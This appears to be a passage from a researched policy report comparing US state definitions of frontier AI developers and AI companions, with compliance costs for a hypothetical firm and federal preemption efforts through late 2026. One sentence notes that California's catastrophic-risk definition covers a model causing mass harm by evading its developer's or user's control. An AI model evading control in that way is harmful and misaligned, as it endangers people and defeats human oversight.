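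Companies often release features gradually, so the memory feature needs careful records. If Fernhill gives memory to 1% of users on 2 October and to everyone on 30 October, Connecticut's companion rules apply as soon as one person in the state can use it for personal conversation. California's child safety law requires a risk assessment before such a change, so the assessment must be dated before the change. In New York, the assistant was already a "covered AI companion", and Fernhill now has to keep the memory feature from users who may be minors.

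The Illinois entry would change if the state enacted its bill on AI companions as introduced, because the bill presumes that a chatbot with memory is a companion.

### Classifying each product or applying the widest definition

Fernhill can classify its products one at a time or apply the widest definition to all of them. If it also sells a coding tool and a maths tutor, it has three products to check against four companion definitions (one each from California and Connecticut, and two from New York). If each of the twelve decisions takes a lawyer ten hours at $600 an hour, the first round costs $72,000. Fernhill must also revisit some of the decisions whenever a product changes.

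Fernhill could instead treat every chatbot as a companion everywhere. This would save legal work and prevent Fernhill from misclassifying a product, but the law with the widest definition, New York's Article 48, also restricts the product. Fernhill would have to check ages nationwide or turn off memory for everyone whose age it hadn't checked, including adults using the coding tool in states with no such rule. Some users would leave rather than upload an identity document.

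A mixed approach is probably cheaper. Fernhill could give every chatbot a crisis protocol and a permanent AI label, which cost little once its engineers have built them. It could then check whether each product falls under the expensive rules, such as New York's restrictions on memory and California's safety programme for children.

The widest approach makes more sense for the frontier laws because their definitions are so similar. Fernhill could treat itself as covered whenever its board approves a run near the threshold, which would have avoided the argument about June. It could also adopt the shortest reporting deadlines. A single procedure would satisfy both states if it used California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury and New York's 72-hour deadline for all others.

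Voluntary compliance also carries some legal risk. A company that chooses to publish a safety protocol and then ignores it may have deceived its customers under ordinary consumer protection law.

Published cost estimates are of little use in making this choice. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that the federal budget would gain roughly $600 billion by 2035 if federal law overrode the states' AI laws. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA represents technology companies and campaigns for a national standard, so it benefits from a high estimate. The estimate measures government finances, not what a company like Fernhill would spend on compliance, and it predates Connecticut's act.

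### Whether the laws are fragmented

On 7 May 2026, CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto Connecticut's bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These totals cover bills on many subjects, so they don't show whether states define the same term differently.

Definitions of a frontier developer are mostly the same across states. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, as did Utah's failed bill. They differ on when a developer's status begins, who shares responsibility for joint training, and whether universities are exempt. Most of these differences don't matter to a company that trains far above the threshold every year.

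The duties attached to these shared terms differ more. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that causes mass harm by evading the control of its developer or user, but Connecticut's does not. An engineer in Connecticut who reports such a danger therefore has the special whistleblower protection only if the model would also help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit one of the listed crimes. California also requires monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger anonymously, whereas Connecticut requires only "reasonable" updates.

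The EU's definition still differs substantially from the American ones. It has a lower threshold, a presumption that a provider can rebut, and no revenue test. A company operating in both the EU and the US therefore has to classify its models twice, regardless of what US states do.

CCIA's complaint is much stronger for AI companions. Without memory, Fernhill's assistant meets the definition in New York's Article 48 but probably none of the other three in force in 2027. With memory, it probably also meets California's and Connecticut's definitions, but perhaps still not the one in New York's Article 47, which requires a product designed to simulate a relationship. New York's own two definitions differ, so the disagreement isn't only a result of fifty legislatures working separately.

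CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that differing definitions of AI products could create uncertainty, according to Keith. He added that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and might lead some services to withdraw from a state. This worry is reasonable for a start-up with one chatbot and no legal department, but it matters little for the frontier definitions, because few small businesses can afford a training run above 10^26 operations.

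### How the definitions are updated

The frontier definitions may diverge because each jurisdiction changes them differently. California relies on a yearly review by its Department of Technology. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this review as a response to the growing number of models that may cross the compute threshold.

For its first review, the California Department of Technology invited comments on "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page until the end of May 2026. It plans to publish the responses under the senders' names. The department's report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. In early August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies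 owe the legislature, listed no report as filed.

The department can only recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, although Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that it "can update" the definition. Senate Bill 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect almost a year later. On the same schedule, a change recommended in January 2027 would apply from January 2028. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach the same performance halves every eight months. At that rate, developers would need about a third as much compute in January 2028 as in January 2027.

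Curl suggests counting all the compute that went into a model, including another developer's original training run, but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Google would be covered, but Airbnb would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's model for customer service. This would close the gap for companies that heavily modify other developers' models. However, "substantial" is much less precise than a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the department must aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Curl also suggests counting a teacher model's compute towards a distilled model, which would be hard to verify because outsiders can rarely check compute today.

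New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can make rules without waiting for a legislative session. It could define "control" and settle how developers should count synthetic data. But an agency normally cannot replace a number that the legislature wrote into a statute, so a rule changing $500 million to $200 million would invite a lawsuit.

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission can revise the 10^23 criterion more easily, because that figure appears only in its guidelines. Connecticut's frontier section has no updating procedure, so any change requires a new act.

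A threshold that officials can change quickly may keep up with the technology, but it makes planning harder. Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations from January 2028. A company that trained one model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2025 could not have known about the change when it planned the run, but it would then become a frontier developer because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

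California's slow procedure for changing its threshold protects developers from sudden changes in coverage, but it also leaves a gap if efficient models become dangerous sooner than expected. A legislature could reduce this conflict between speed and predictability by letting an agency move the threshold within a fixed range, with a year's notice and no effect on models trained earlier. Developers could then plan their next training run, and the agency would not need a new statute for each change. The drawback is that older models excluded by the previous threshold would stay outside the law even if one turned out to be dangerous.

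### Federal preemption by December 2026

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and Congress had passed no general law preempting them by early December 2026. President Trump's administration has instead relied mainly on executive action.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is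 right that the order repeals no state law by itself. Each remains in force unless a court blocks it or the state gives in to the pressure.

The clearest result so far is in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 after the Justice Department and xAI both sued over it, but before any court had ruled. The department also filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images, and in August a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department does not appear to have sued over any state law that defines frontier developers or companions.

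In October the Justice Department merged the original task force into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force works partly on foreign actors and criminals who misuse AI, but it also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits involving AI, so it could still challenge a state law.

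In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal named. Even a final statement would express only the agency's view, and a court would have to decide whether that view was correct.

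Congress has considered broader preemption. In March, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that the administration considers too burdensome, while naming child protection as a priority, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI systems. States would have kept their power over how people use those systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the state's failed frontier bill, said of such a freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

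The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors. Under Trahan's November summary, this would become "floor preemption", in which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one.

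The following results are inferred from the published descriptions of each measure.

| Federal measure | State frontier definitions | State companion definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Survive unless a court blocks a particular law | Same |
| Proposed FTC policy statement | Survive unless a court adopts its reasoning | Same |
| June discussion draft | Mostly suspended for three years in California, New York and Illinois; Connecticut unclear | Probably survive as rules on use |
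| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Survive for whistleblower rules; lose most of their effect elsewhere | Survive |
| Trahan's revision | Survive where the state's duties are more protective | Survive |

Connecticut's frontier definitions would keep almost all their effect under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because section 2 of Connecticut's law regulates how developers treat employees, not what they disclose about risk. California's definitions would keep some effect because the whistleblower chapter of Senate Bill 53 relies on them. New York's would have little effect unless a court interpreted the word "new" as exempting obligations that already existed.

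Trahan's version does not specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending could count as large under the federal bill but not under California's law. Another with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would count as large only under California's law. Because each definition covers companies that the other does not, a court would have to compare the laws duty by duty. For example, the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, while a stricter state duty on the same company might remain in force.

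California law already provides for some coordination with federal rules without preemption. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer that follows it then complies with the state's incident rules. The Department of Technology must also align the definitions it recommends with any federal ones, as far as the purposes of the state law allow.

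Congress still looks unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that Trahan may advance her revision without Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

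If passed as introduced, the FRONTIER Act would displace state duties on frontier developers, a term the states already define in nearly the same way. It would do little about the differences that trouble companies most, because California, Connecticut and New York would still have four definitions of an AI companion among them.
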